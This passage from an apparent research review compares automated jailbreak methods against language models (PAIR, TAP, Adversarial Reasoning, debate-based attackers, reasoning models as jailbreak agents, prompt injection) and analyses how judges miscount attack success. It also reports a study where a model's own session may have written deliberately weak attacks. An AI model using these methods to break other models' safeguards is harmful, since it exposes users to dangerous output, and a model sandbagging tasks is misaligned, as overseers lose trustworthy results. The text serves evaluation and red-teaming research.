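Yuan and colleagues counted the techniques that recurred in the search against Llama-2. All ten retained systems used attack templates. They also combined parts of successful prompts and altered them at random, a method borrowed from genetics. Eight tried to suppress the target's usual refusals as well. The researchers note that these ideas come from published work that would have been in the meta agent's training data, and they regard the repetition as a weakness of the search.

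Combining two successful prompts serves a similar purpose to HarmTransform's synthesiser, but no agent has to argue for either prompt. The target's replies and the judge's scores determine which prompts are kept. The system from the Qwen3-8B search takes part of its name from counterexample-guided synthesis, a programming technique in which one component proposes a program and a checker responds with a case where it fails. If the attack works as its name suggests, the failing case is the closest equivalent to an objection in a debate, though it comes from a test rather than an opinion.

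The search needed a good example in its starting archive of how to use feedback from the target and the judge. Two systems in the archive could use this feedback. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own work, succeeded on only 4% of requests against Llama-2, while a modified version of Adversarial Reasoning succeeded on about 50%. Adversarial Reasoning ranks and refines candidate lines of reasoning by how confident the judge is that an attack failed, so it can tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. When the researchers removed Adversarial Reasoning from the archive, the search stopped improving after the second generation, even though the meta agent could still query the target and the judge.

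The choice of designer mattered too. With DeepSeek-R1 as the meta agent, the search improved only slightly on its starting archive.

### Did debate get a fair trial?

None of the recurring techniques that Yuan and colleagues report involves agents responding to one another's proposals. They did include debate in an earlier experiment, which applied an existing design search to red teaming without adapting it. The search started from general-purpose reasoning systems, including Du and colleagues' debate method, which succeeded on 0% of requests against Llama-2 7B.

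This is little evidence about debate, because the other designs in that set also did poorly. Asking the target directly, reasoning step by step and assigning expert roles also scored 0%, and the best of the eight designs, Self-Refine, scored 6%. None of them could query the target or the judge during an attack. Llama-2 is also a hard target even for methods that can make such queries. PAIR, for example, scored 0% against the same model in Mehrotra and colleagues' test.

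The researchers then left debate out of the archive for the main search. The meta agent could have reinvented it, since debate between models is well known in the literature. But the researchers instructed it to study and beat Adversarial Reasoning, which they described as the state of the art, and the search tended to settle on similar designs. The meta agent may never have tried a debate, or it may have written one that lost to the other two candidates in its generation.

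A fairer trial would add a debate to the starting archive, with the same access to the target and the judge as the other entries. If later generations dropped the exchange between debaters and kept only the scoring, that would be evidence against debate. The researchers would need to repeat the search several times because each selection depends so heavily on 16 requests, but at $500 to $1,000 a run they could afford to.

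## How is a successful attack counted, and do the counts hold for current models?

Researchers mainly count successful attacks by searching each reply for refusal phrases, having a model classify the reply as harmful or not, or having people label it. The success rates of HarmTransform, ADJ and X-Teaming depend on judges. A trial of debate within AgenticRed's search would too, because the search keeps whichever design the judge scores highest. If a judge mistakes evasive replies for harmful ones, an attack that produces many of them will look strong.

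### Three counts of the same replies

Phrase matching is the method that takes the least compute. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses it as the main measure for about 215,000 replies. A reply counts as a jailbreak if it has at least ten characters, isn't an error or block from the provider, and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. The paper also reports the verdicts of a model judge.

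The table below uses ten invented replies to show how far the three counts can diverge.

| Reply | No refusal phrase | Model judge | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain refusal | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| 2. Refusal in unusual words | Success | Failure | Failure |
| 3. Apology, then a full answer | Failure | Success | Success |
| 4. Agreement to help, then the request repeated | Success | Success | Failure |
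| 5. General remarks on the topic | Success | Failure | Failure |
| 6. Confident answer with no usable content | Success | Success | Failure |
| 7. Answer to a different, harmless question | Success | Failure | Failure |
| 8. Incoherent text | Success | Failure | Failure |
| 9. Full answer | Success | Success | Success |
| 10. Full answer | Success | Success | Success |
| **Success rate** | **80%** | **50%** | **30%** |

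Replies 4 to 8 neither refuse nor help the attacker. Phrase matching counts all five as successes, while this judge counts two. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) reports that even advanced models often accept replies like number 4, which only rephrase the question, as successes. *AutoJailbreak* (2024) puts replies that neither refuse nor contain harmful information in a separate category called hallucination.

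Reply 3 shows the opposite error. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, read a sample of confirmed jailbreaks of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. About a fifth opened with refusing, defensive or educational language, and most of these then supplied what the attacker wanted. Phrase matching or a person reading only the opening would miss many of these jailbreaks.

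Replies that neither refuse nor help can be very common. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges with human labels on two datasets. One dataset contains 330 replies from GPT-4o mini and leaves out explicit refusals. Human labelers counted only 73 of these replies (22%) as successes, while phrase matching would have counted nearly all 330.

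Human labels don't follow a single standard either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counts faulty instructions as harmful if the model was trying to comply, whereas in other labelling schemes the label depends on whether the reply would help someone do harm. A reply that confidently gives an unworkable method could therefore count as a success in one study and a failure in another.

### How judging errors distort comparisons

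A judge can get the overall rate nearly right while making many mistakes. Mu's figures imply that, on the 330 replies, the JailbreakBench judge flagged 85 as successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real ones. It therefore measured a success rate of 26%, compared with 22% from human labels.

The judge's errors nearly cancelled out because of the mix of successes and failures among the replies. It detected 75% of the real successes and wrongly flagged 12% of the failures as successes. At the same error rates, an attack with a true success rate of 5% would score 15%, and one with a true rate of 80% would score 63%. The weak attack's score would be three times its true rate, and the gap between the two attacks would shrink from 75 points to 48.

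The most accurate of the six judges, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each. It wrongly counted only about 4% of failed attacks as successes. Its developers created the other dataset in the comparison, but JADES led on both.

A judge's false alarms inflate the measured success rate more when an attack makes repeated attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time. An attack that never works would then appear to succeed on 1% of requests with one attempt each, but on about 60% with 90 attempts, PAIR's maximum. HarmTransform sends one new request per original, so this error inflates its success rate much less than that of PAIR or ADJ, which test many prompts.

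*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows how bad this can get. People labelled 6,642 replies that an automated judge, a version of StrongReject, had already flagged as harmful. They agreed on only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper prints this as 78%, but its own counts and its chart of scores point to 22%.)

StrongReject did well in Mu's comparison, with 93% accuracy on the 330 replies. Mu used a different version, but the number of failed attempts probably matters too. One attack in the coin-flip study, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request. If 10 of the 10,000 replies are harmful and the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, it produces about 50 false alarms, so most of the replies it flags are harmless even though it is right more than 99% of the time.

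The study also tested four other judges on an evenly balanced sample of these flagged replies, and their accuracy was close to 50%. This result is narrower than the title suggests, because one judge had already flagged every reply in the sample as harmful, which excludes most ordinary refusals, and those are easy to classify.

The paper suggests multiplying an attack's reported success rate by the share of flagged replies that people confirm are harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. The paper also recommends collecting several flagged replies per request. If each has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of *N* replies is harmful is 1 − 0.78ᴺ, or 71% for five replies and 92% for ten. The actual increase will probably be smaller, since a judge that wrongly flags one reply may wrongly flag similar ones.

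### Did the target answer the original request?

Rewriting a request can produce a false success even if the judge reads the reply correctly. In the stop-sign example, a judge that compares the reply with the rewritten request will count a success because the target complied with that request. The judge has to compare the reply with the original request.

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), two of the researchers labelled 2,000 replies by hand, without knowing which attack or target had produced them. They counted a reply as a jailbreak only if they judged it both harmful and relevant to the request.

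HarmTransform's two scores don't measure whether the reply fulfills the original request. An attack could count as effective even if the target model interpreted the disguised request literally and gave a harmless answer.

If only 22% of the replies HarmTransform counted as successes because they weren't refusals were useful, as in Mu's dataset, its 36 successes would fall to about 8. The true share may be very different, and it may vary between methods. In ADJ's tests, PAIR's average harmful score was 64% of its phrase-based success rate, while black-box ADJ's was 89%. A comparison based only on refusals could therefore favour the wrong method.

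### One model in every role

Zhu used DeepSeek-V3 to write and judge HarmTransform's requests, and possibly as the target too. If a model misses the harm in a disguised request, it may also miss it in its own reply, and a successful attack would then go uncounted. A judge that reads the original request is less likely to make this mistake.

Safety training can also interfere with the attacker and the judge. A judge may refuse to assess a harmful reply, which is why Mu used an uncensored model. An attacker may refuse to write the prompt, and the target then looks robust only because it was never attacked. If the same model serves as attacker, judge and target, an update changes all three at once, and the success rate alone can't be used to tell whether the target became safer or the attacker became weaker.

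Using different models in different roles would help with some of this, but their errors may still overlap. In the coin-flip study, one judge was right on 54% of a balanced sample but on only 17% of the replies that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, its accuracy would have been near 54% on those replies too.

### HAJailBench: a debate about the verdict

In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) use debate to judge attacks, not to write them. They tested their judge on HAJailBench, a set of 11,100 human-labelled replies. The replies come from 11 target configurations, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and respond to 100 harmful requests, either unaltered or rewritten by one of 11 attacks.

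An annotator and two model judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek, each scored every reply from 1 to 10 for how much it would help someone do harm. If any two of the three scores differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators reviewed the reply without seeing the models' scores.

By these labels, the unaltered requests succeeded 5% of the time, PAIR and TAP 19% each, and X-Teaming 52%. HarmTransform's experiment has no comparable baseline for unaltered requests. The attacks may not have faced the same mix of targets, so the tie between PAIR and TAP doesn't contradict TAP's lead in Mehrotra and colleagues' tests.

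The debating judge first screens out clear refusals and picks five safety aspects relevant to the case. A critic then argues that the reply is unsafe, and a defender offers more innocent interpretations. The two can stop early if they agree or start repeating themselves. A third agent reads the exchange and gives a score from 1 to 10, which determines whether the attack counts as a success.

The table below gives each judge's agreement with the human labels as Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If a judge and the human labelers each count 30% of replies as successes, they will agree on 58% of replies by chance, so a κ of 0.76 means they agree on about 90%.

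| Judge | κ | Cost per 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.759 | $9.03 |
| Qwen3-14B, three rounds of debate | 0.733 | $4.13 |
| Qwen3-14B, same system without debate | 0.571 | $1.24 |
| Qwen3-14B, JailJudge (several agents that vote) | 0.555 | $4.30 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | −0.006 | $0.12 |

With debate, a small model judged almost as well as GPT-4o alone, at less than half the cost. The gap of 0.026 is about one percentage point of agreement in the 30% example. Some of the gap may come from the labelling, because GPT-4o's scores helped decide which labels got a second review. If the first annotator and both model judges made the same mistake, nobody looked at the reply again.

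JailJudge costs slightly more and does much worse, which suggests that the improvement isn't simply due to extra calls. But a cheaper control is missing. Running the version without debate three times would cost $3.72, and a majority vote among those runs might recover part of the gain.

One round of debate raised κ from 0.571 to 0.696, about three-quarters of the total improvement. It reached 0.714 after two rounds and peaked at 0.733 after three, then fell slightly to 0.726 after four and 0.722 after five. Three rounds were therefore enough, and two may do nearly as well, since the differences after the second round are small and the paper gives no margins of error.

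Chao and colleagues used an earlier version of Llama Guard as the judge in their main test of PAIR. The newer version's poor agreement with people here doesn't prove that their figures are wrong, since the version and the replies were different, but it is a good reason to check a judge against people before using it on a new set of attacks. HAJailBench can't provide that check for debate-generated prompts, since none of its 11 attacks uses debate.

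### Fifteen conversations with newer models

*ADVERSA*, a 2026 pilot by Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues, tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. One attacker model pursued five harmful objectives against each target, in a single conversation of up to ten rounds per objective. Ordinary models refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, so the researchers trained a version of Llama-3.1-70B to write them. The three targets also served as judges and each scored every reply from 1 to 5. A median score of 4 or more counted as a jailbreak.

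Four of the 15 conversations (26.7%) ended in a jailbreak. Two were with Claude, one with Gemini and one with GPT-5.2. Three of the jailbreaks came in the first round and one in the second. Eight further rounds produced no jailbreaks in the other 11 conversations.

Fifteen cases are too few to estimate the success rate precisely or to rank the three models. The 95% Wilson interval for the overall rate, four out of fifteen, runs from about 11% to 52%. The interval is 12% to 77% for Claude, which was jailbroken in two of five cases, and 4% to 62% for each of the other two models, which were jailbroken in one of five. These intervals are probably too narrow as a guide to other requests, because the pilot used only five objectives and two of the four jailbreaks came from the same misinformation objective.

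Published attack success rates for GPT-5.2 vary widely with the test. The pilot found 20%, while Yuan and colleagues' comparison found 38.5% for PAIR and 88% for AgenticRed. The technology site VentureBeat cites a red-teaming evaluation by Promptfoo in which the rate rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% in multi-turn tests.

Any two of the pilot's three judges gave the same score in 41% to 60% of rounds, depending on the pair. Most disagreements were about whether a reply was a hard refusal (1) or a soft one (2), and neither counts as a jailbreak. All three judges agreed on each of the four jailbreaks. The low agreement therefore casts more doubt on the detailed scores than on the 26.7% jailbreak rate.

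Judges gave replies from their own model an average score of 1.87 and replies from other models 1.76. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion about self-judging from such a small difference.

In preliminary conversations of 30 rounds, the attacker drifted away from its task and copied the target's friendly tone. By rounds 20 to 30, it was thanking the target without asking for anything harmful. The researchers attribute this to the attacker having been trained on single messages. They shortened the conversations to ten rounds and told the attacker to stick to its objective, which reduced the drift but didn't eliminate it. The attacker also refused three times to write an attack, always against Gemini, so Gemini's rate is based on fewer real attacks than the other models' rates.

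### Automated attacks on current models

Franco provides much more data, with 7,826 harmful requests and three Anthropic models from 2026. An attempt counts as successful only if at least four of five judges, each from a different developer, classify the reply as harmful. PAP, the persuasion method, rewrites each request only once, unlike TAP and PAIR. The fixed disguises include encodings and standard role-play instructions.

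| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR | 7.7% | 4.7% | – |
| PAP | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.2% | under 0.1% | – |

The PAIR runs covered only part of the request set, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

These rates are far below the 60% that TAP achieved against Claude 3 Opus, but the tests were very different. Franco used a much broader set of requests than Mehrotra and colleagues, a panel of judges instead of one, and at most three steps of search instead of ten. Newer models may well be more resistant, but we can't tell by how much from these results.

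The measured success rate still depends heavily on which judge is used and how many judges must agree. On the same 6,840 replies, the strictest judge confirmed 20% as harmful and the most lenient 66.5%. For TAP and PAP combined, the success rate against Opus 4.8 is 10.4% if one of five judges is enough, 5.8% if four must agree and 1.4% if all five must. Opus 4.8 appears slightly more vulnerable than Fable 5.1 when one judge is enough, but less vulnerable when four must agree. The June version of Franco's study used a majority of three judges and reported 11.5% for TAP against Opus 4.8, compared with 8.5% under the later rule.

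The panel reads only replies that a scorer flagged during the attack, so it can remove false alarms but can't find jailbreaks that the scorer missed. People also did not check the confirmed cases on a large scale.

Some of the differences between models come from how often they reply. Fable 5 gave a non-empty answer to 56% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got an answer, TAP succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. Declining to answer does protect users, but the lower overall success rate against Fable 5 doesn't show that its answers are safer under TAP.

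Fable 5.1 looks much weaker than Fable 5 against PAP, though part of the difference may be due to the newer attacker model Franco used for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 offers some independent support for the difference. It reports that Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It also reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which is compatible with Franco's 1,282 confirmed jailbreaks because most jailbreaks may be less severe.

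Even for well-defended models, the success rate depends on the number of attempts. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that adaptive attacks on the older Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%, so some cases seem to resist repeated attack.

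A newer result concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. These rates don't measure how well Opus 5 refuses harmful requests from its own user, which are a different kind of attack.

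Neither Franco nor Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues tested prompts generated by debate. Anthropic's summary of its robustness findings doesn't identify the attack methods, and it is unclear whether developers or government institutes have tried debate against current models. Debate's success rate can't simply be inferred from TAP's, because the choice of model can affect one method more than another. Among attempts that got an answer, TAP's success rate ranged from 9.7% to 12.1% across the three models Franco tested, while PAP's ranged from 0.7% to 9.5%.

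## Does debate beat a single attacker given the same budget?

No published study appears to have tested debating attackers against a single attacker on the same budget. In the existing experiments, the debating system also makes more model calls and sometimes gets more information from the target. Studies of single attackers show how much these advantages can help. Equal-budget comparisons on ordinary questions have mostly been unfavourable to debate.

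### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison gives both methods the same attacker model, tokens, queries to the target, feedback, judge and requests. Changing the attacker model alone can substantially change the success rate. Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama-3 8B with two attacker models in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*. Replacing Vicuna with the stronger Mixtral raised PAIR's success rate from 20% to 66% and TAP's from 18% to 76%. HarmTransform's lead over a single rewrite was smaller, at 12 points.

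Tokens measure computation better than calls do, because debaters read one another's statements. According to *FREE-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025), the number of tokens used in a general debate grows with *NR*²*V* + *N*²*RV* + *NR*|*q*|, for *N* agents, *R* rounds, statements of up to *V* tokens and a question of length |*q*|. Doubling the number of agents doubles the number of calls but quadruples the middle term. *iMAD* (2025) reports that a debating system usually uses three to five times as many tokens as a single agent.

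A fair comparison has to match feedback as well as the number of queries, because two methods can query the target equally often and learn different amounts. PAIR's attacker sees the full reply and a score, while D2D's usually sees only a verdict.

### Eight tries or one debate

HarmTransform succeeded on 36% of requests with eight calls per request, and a single rewrite succeeded on 24% with one call. A single attacker with eight calls could write eight separate rewrites. If each had an independent 24% chance of success, and the attacker could check which ones worked, the attacker would succeed on about 89% of requests (1 − 0.76⁸), far more than HarmTransform's 36%.

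Neither assumption is safe. Some requests are harder to disguise than others, so failures concentrate on those. Suppose half the requests have a 44% chance of success per try and the other half have 4%. The average is still 24%, but eight tries succeed on only 63% of requests. If 24 requests in 100 always work and the rest never do, eight tries succeed on only 24%, the same as one try.

Real attacks show strong clustering. Sabbaghi and colleagues ran PAIR for 15 iterations against Llama-2 instead of the usual three, and it found only two more jailbreaks, 11% of its total. That implies about 18 successes in 50 requests, 16 of them in the first three iterations. If each further set of three iterations had succeeded on the same share of the remaining requests, PAIR would have reached about 85% instead of 36%. They also found that PAIR's attacker tends to drift from the original request after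 a few refusals, so later tries are often worse than the first ones.

The same paper measured how much an attacker gains by trying many prompts on the target instead of one. The researchers developed up to 240 prompts per request against an open stand-in model, then tried them on commercial models. On GPT-4o, sending only the prompt that had done best on the stand-in succeeded on 34% of requests, while sending all of them succeeded on 94%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate rose only from 4% to 10%. If each of the 240 prompts had an independent 0.4% chance of working, at least one would have worked on 62% of requests.

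HarmTransform can't use this route because it never queries the target while writing. An attacker with eight rewrites and no replies from the target doesn't know which one to send, and a random pick succeeds 24% of the time, as before. The attacker can still check whether a rewrite has kept the original request's intent, and four rewrites plus four checks also take eight calls. If the tries are independent and the check is as good as Zhu's judge, at least one rewrite would almost always keep the intent, and the target would answer about 31% of the requests sent. Debate's lead would then shrink from 12 points to 5. This is only an estimate from published totals, but it suggests that a very simple use of the same budget could recover more than half of debate's gain.

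### How close the debate studies came

The table shows which conditions each comparison met. Where the methods differ, it gives the difference if known.

| Comparison | Attacker model | Calls or tokens | Target queries | Feedback | Judge | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmTransform and one rewrite | Same | 8 calls to 1 | Same | Same (none) | Same | Same |
| HarmTransform and self-reflection | Same | 8 calls to 2 or 3 | Same | Same (none) | Same | Same |
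| HarmTransform and opening statements | Same | 8 calls to 4 or 5 | Same | Same (none) | Same | Same |
| ADJ and PAIR | Probably different | ADJ costs 2.1 to 4.3 times as much | Not matched | Different | Same | Same |
| ADJ with and without a defender | Same | More with a defender | Twice as many per round with a defender | Different | Same | Same |
| D2D and a single agent | Probably the same | More per iteration for D2D | Unclear | Unclear | Same | Same |

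None of the six comparisons gives debate and the single attacker the same amount of computation. HarmTransform's comparisons are the closest to fair, since the number of calls is the only listed condition that differs. Zhu limited the self-reflecting model to one round of reflection to make it comparable with one round of debate, but a round of debate among three agents takes three calls.

ADJ's defender and D2D's second debater show the larger effects, but in less controlled comparisons. The case for debate therefore depends partly on what a single attacker could do with the same resources.

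### More computation for one attacker

Adversarial Reasoning, an attack by Sabbaghi and colleagues, is a much more elaborate single-attacker method. The same model writes 16 prompts from a set of instructions, explains why some scored better than others, and revises the instructions accordingly. Each iteration produces eight revised sets. The search keeps the best 32 sets and continues from the highest-scoring one, so it can return to an older set if the new ones score worse.

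The score uses the target's probabilities to measure how likely it is to begin its reply by agreeing. It can therefore distinguish two prompts even if the target refuses both. Over 15 iterations, the attack uses 240 replies from the target and, by the paper's count, 1,920 score calculations (the paper's formula gives 1,792).

With Mixtral as the attacker in every method, the search succeeded on 88% of 50 HarmBench requests against Llama-3 8B, compared with 76% for TAP and 66% for PAIR. With the weaker Vicuna as the attacker, it succeeded on 64%, compared with 18% for TAP and 20% for PAIR. The search with Vicuna therefore came close to PAIR with Mixtral, almost making up for the weaker attacker, although no agent had to defend a proposal against a rival.

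Extra computation does not fully explain this result. PAIR gained little from its extra iterations, while Adversarial Reasoning found 37% of its jailbreaks against Llama-2 after the third iteration. When the researchers reversed the ranking of the prompts, the model gave the opposite advice and the success rate fell, even though the number of calls was the same. The quality of the feedback must therefore matter. Adversarial Reasoning also needs probabilities from the target model or an open stand-in, which neither PAIR nor a debate would normally have.

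The step most relevant to debate is the model's explanation of the ranking. This explanation is criticism, but unlike the criticism in HarmTransform, it is based on a measurement.

### One reasoning model acting alone

A model trained to reason at length can propose, criticise and revise an idea before it sends a message. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four such models a standing instruction to jailbreak another model and had each hold a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models. The researchers wrote 70 harmful requests for the test. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

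The paper's overall success rate of 97.14% is easy to misread. It counts a request as a success if any of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced a 5, which happened for 68 of the 70 requests. If the pairs were independent, a success rate of about 9% per pair would be enough to reach that total. The rates for individual attackers are pooled too, over nine targets each:

| Attacker | Requests with a success on at least one target |
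|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% |

The attacks still clearly had an effect. When the researchers sent the requests directly, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply to only 4% of them, the highest rate of any target. In the conversations, at least one of the four attackers got a top-scoring reply from DeepSeek-V3 for 90% of the requests, but from Claude 4 Sonnet for only 3%.

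All four attackers had the same instructions, yet their results ranged from 13% to 90%, which is another reason to hold the attacker model fixed. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target and sometimes misunderstood its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. A second agent might have caught either mistake, but a simple check of each message before it was sent might have caught them too.

Hagendorff and colleagues didn't compare their attackers with a debate, with PAIR, or with the same models without reasoning. Their results show that one capable model can attack effectively alone when it has ten chances to read the target's replies, but not that it would beat a debate. The number of calls also seems an even less useful measure of budget here, because one call to a reasoning model may involve more text than a whole debate between models that answer immediately. HarmTransform's debaters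 use DeepSeek-V3, which, unlike DeepSeek-R1, isn't a dedicated reasoning model, so some of what debate added there might come from letting the model reason at greater length.

### Separating the critic from the attacker

In a single-attacker loop, the attacker usually both explains why the last attempt failed and writes the next one. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, tested which agent should do each job. Their targets are agents that use tools in simulated workplaces, and an attack succeeds only if the target carries out the malicious action. The attacks are either direct, where the attacker gives the instruction to the target, or indirect, where it uses prompt injection.

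After a failed attempt, the criticism and the next attack each come from either the session that just resisted the attack or a separate session that receives a record of it. All sessions in a comparison use the same model, so differences in ability can't explain the results.

| Who criticises | Who writes the next attack | Direct | Indirect | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 73.1% | 49.4% | 57.3% |
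| Target's session | Separate session | 76.0% | 56.8% | 63.2% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 53.7% | 42.8% | 46.2% |

The target's session produces better criticism, probably because it still contains everything the target read and did during the attempt. Kang and colleagues tested this by removing the target's reasoning from the record before asking for criticism. Success rates fell by 6 to 17 points in the four settings they tried.

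Asking the same session to write the next attack lowered the overall success rate by 17 points. Much of the drop came from refusals, which rose from 14% of tasks to 48%. In one setup, however, the target's session refused only 3.6% of tasks, and the success rate of direct attacks still fell by 25 points. The researchers say this is consistent with the model deliberately writing weak attacks, but they rightly don't claim to know its motive, since it may just be worse at writing attacks in that context.

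This is a useful comparison for debate because each failed attempt seems to involve one criticism and one new proposal, however the roles are divided. If the limit on attempts was also the same, extra calls explain little of the gain from 57.3% to 63.2%. The paper doesn't report the limit, the number of tasks or the number of runs, so the equal budget is an assumption and the margin of error can't be calculated. Its breakdown for direct attacks in the Workflow domain also appears to repeat the figures for the Telecom domain, which makes the largest reported improvement hard to check.

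In a smaller test on GPT-5.5, target criticism with a separate attacker again came first in all four settings, by 2 to 11 points over the alternatives. The other two configurations swapped places in three of the four settings, although the researchers report that the ordering stayed the same. Having the target write its own attacks was therefore less of a disadvantage on the newer model.

None of these configurations is a debate, because the critic doesn't propose a rival attack and the attacker responds to criticism only by writing a new attack. A debate system that also divides the work between sessions could gain from the division even if the debate contributed nothing.

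### Debate against sampling on ordinary questions

Researchers have compared debate with equal-budget alternatives much more carefully for questions with correct answers than for adversarial prompts. The usual alternative is self-consistency, in which one model answers several times independently and the most common answer becomes the final one.

In *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025) allowed every method up to 16 generated answers per problem. They tried three debate setups, ranging from two debaters over eight rounds to eight debaters over two rounds. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of math problems.

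| Model | Voting | Self-refinement | Debate, 2 × 8 | Debate, 4 × 4 | Debate, 8 × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.5% | 46.4% | 51.5% | 52.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 72.1% | 59.4% | 69.2% | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.3% | 71.5% | 76.0% | 78.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 83.1% | 76.8% | 78.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.4% | 73.4% | 77.2% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 75.1% | 77.2% | 79.0% | 79.2% |

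When each method produces the same number of answers, debate beats a model that keeps revising its own answer, but voting does at least as well as debate on every model except GPT-4o mini, where debate leads by 0.4 points. Debate tends to improve with more debaters and fewer rounds, which makes it more like voting. Debaters use extra tokens to read one another's answers, although they can stop early if they agree.

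Debate looks better on AIME, a set of 60 competition problems. The paper emphasises the benefit for small models, and the 1.5B model's accuracy doubled from 2.2% to 4.4%, which is about one more problem solved. On GPT-4o, voting scored 16.7% and debate 13.3%, a difference of two problems.

The paper's best evidence for debate comes from problems that only one of four debaters got right at first. After four rounds, the final answer was correct 64% of the time. A vote on the first answers could have picked the correct one only by chance in a tie. The debaters must therefore often have recognised a good solution when they saw one, an ability an attacker would want in a critic.

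*Debate or Vote* compares five-agent debates with a vote on the five agents' first answers. For Qwen2.5 7B, average accuracy over seven tasks was 72.1% for one agent, 73.8% for the best debate and 76.9% for the vote. For Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Even the shortest debates needed about three times as many model calls as the vote.

This fits the paper's martingale model, in which debate doesn't improve beliefs on average. For example, an agent's belief might be represented by an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. The agent reads five other agents' answers and adds a ball for each. If the others hold the same beliefs, on average three of the five new balls will be for the right answer, so its expected share stays at 60%. The model leaves out any ability to recognise a good argument, and the paper reports that debate improves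 when correct answers have more influence than wrong ones.

Matching by tokens gives similar results, with one exception. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and several multi-agent systems the same thinking budget on questions that require combining several facts. *PACE* (2026), which reanalyses what appear to be the same results, finds that debate led by 7.7 points at 100 thinking tokens. The single agent led by about a point at 500 tokens and by 2 to 4 points from 1,000 to 10,000. At 100 tokens, both kinds of system produced truncated reasoning, so debate's one clear win came at a budget too small to be of much practical interest.

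Even matching the requested thinking budget is imperfect, because visible text doesn't count towards it and a system could do some of its reasoning there. At the 100-token setting, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent wrote 138 visible words per question, while a multi-agent system that worked in sequence wrote 527. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* defends matching the requested budget because the reported token counts are unreliable. An attack study would have the same problem with any commercial model that hides its reasoning.

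A fair comparison also has to give both methods the same amount of tuning. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, tested several debate designs on seven question sets with GPT-3.5 and found that none reliably beat voting or other ways of combining independent answers. Liang and colleagues' design, which tells one debater to disagree, did worst on medical questions, but it did best when that debater was told to agree 90% of the time. On counter-intuitive arithmetic, more disagreement helped. The best setting carried over to GPT-4 but not to Mixtral. A debate or an attack tuned on the test questions can therefore look much better than it would on new ones.

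Debate sometimes does no better than a single response. In an experiment on general-knowledge questions from *Debate Only When Necessary* (2025), a single response and a six-call debate both scored 70.74%. A version that debated only when the first answer seemed doubtful scored 71.18% with an average of 2.53 calls.

How far this applies to attacks depends on whether the attacker can query the target. An attack has no correct answer to vote for, and the most common wording among 16 rewrites isn't necessarily a good one. But an attacker that can test its candidates doesn't need a vote, because it needs only one of them to work. If five independent answers each have a 60% chance of being right, and there is only one wrong answer, a majority is right 68% of the time, while at least one is right 99% of the time. Sampling should therefore compete with debate even better than it does in mathematics,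 provided the attacker can query the target. If it can't, sampling loses its main advantage, and debaters' ability to recognise a good idea could matter more.

### Telling diversity, criticism and extra calls apart

Debate might help because several agents have different ideas, because they criticise one another, or just because they make more model calls. The evidence on diversity is not encouraging. Yang and colleagues mixed models from three families on mathematics problems, and the group usually did worse than its best member. In HarmTransform, using opening statements from three personas worked no better than using one model without them. Branching helped TAP a great deal, but TAP could test its branches on the target.

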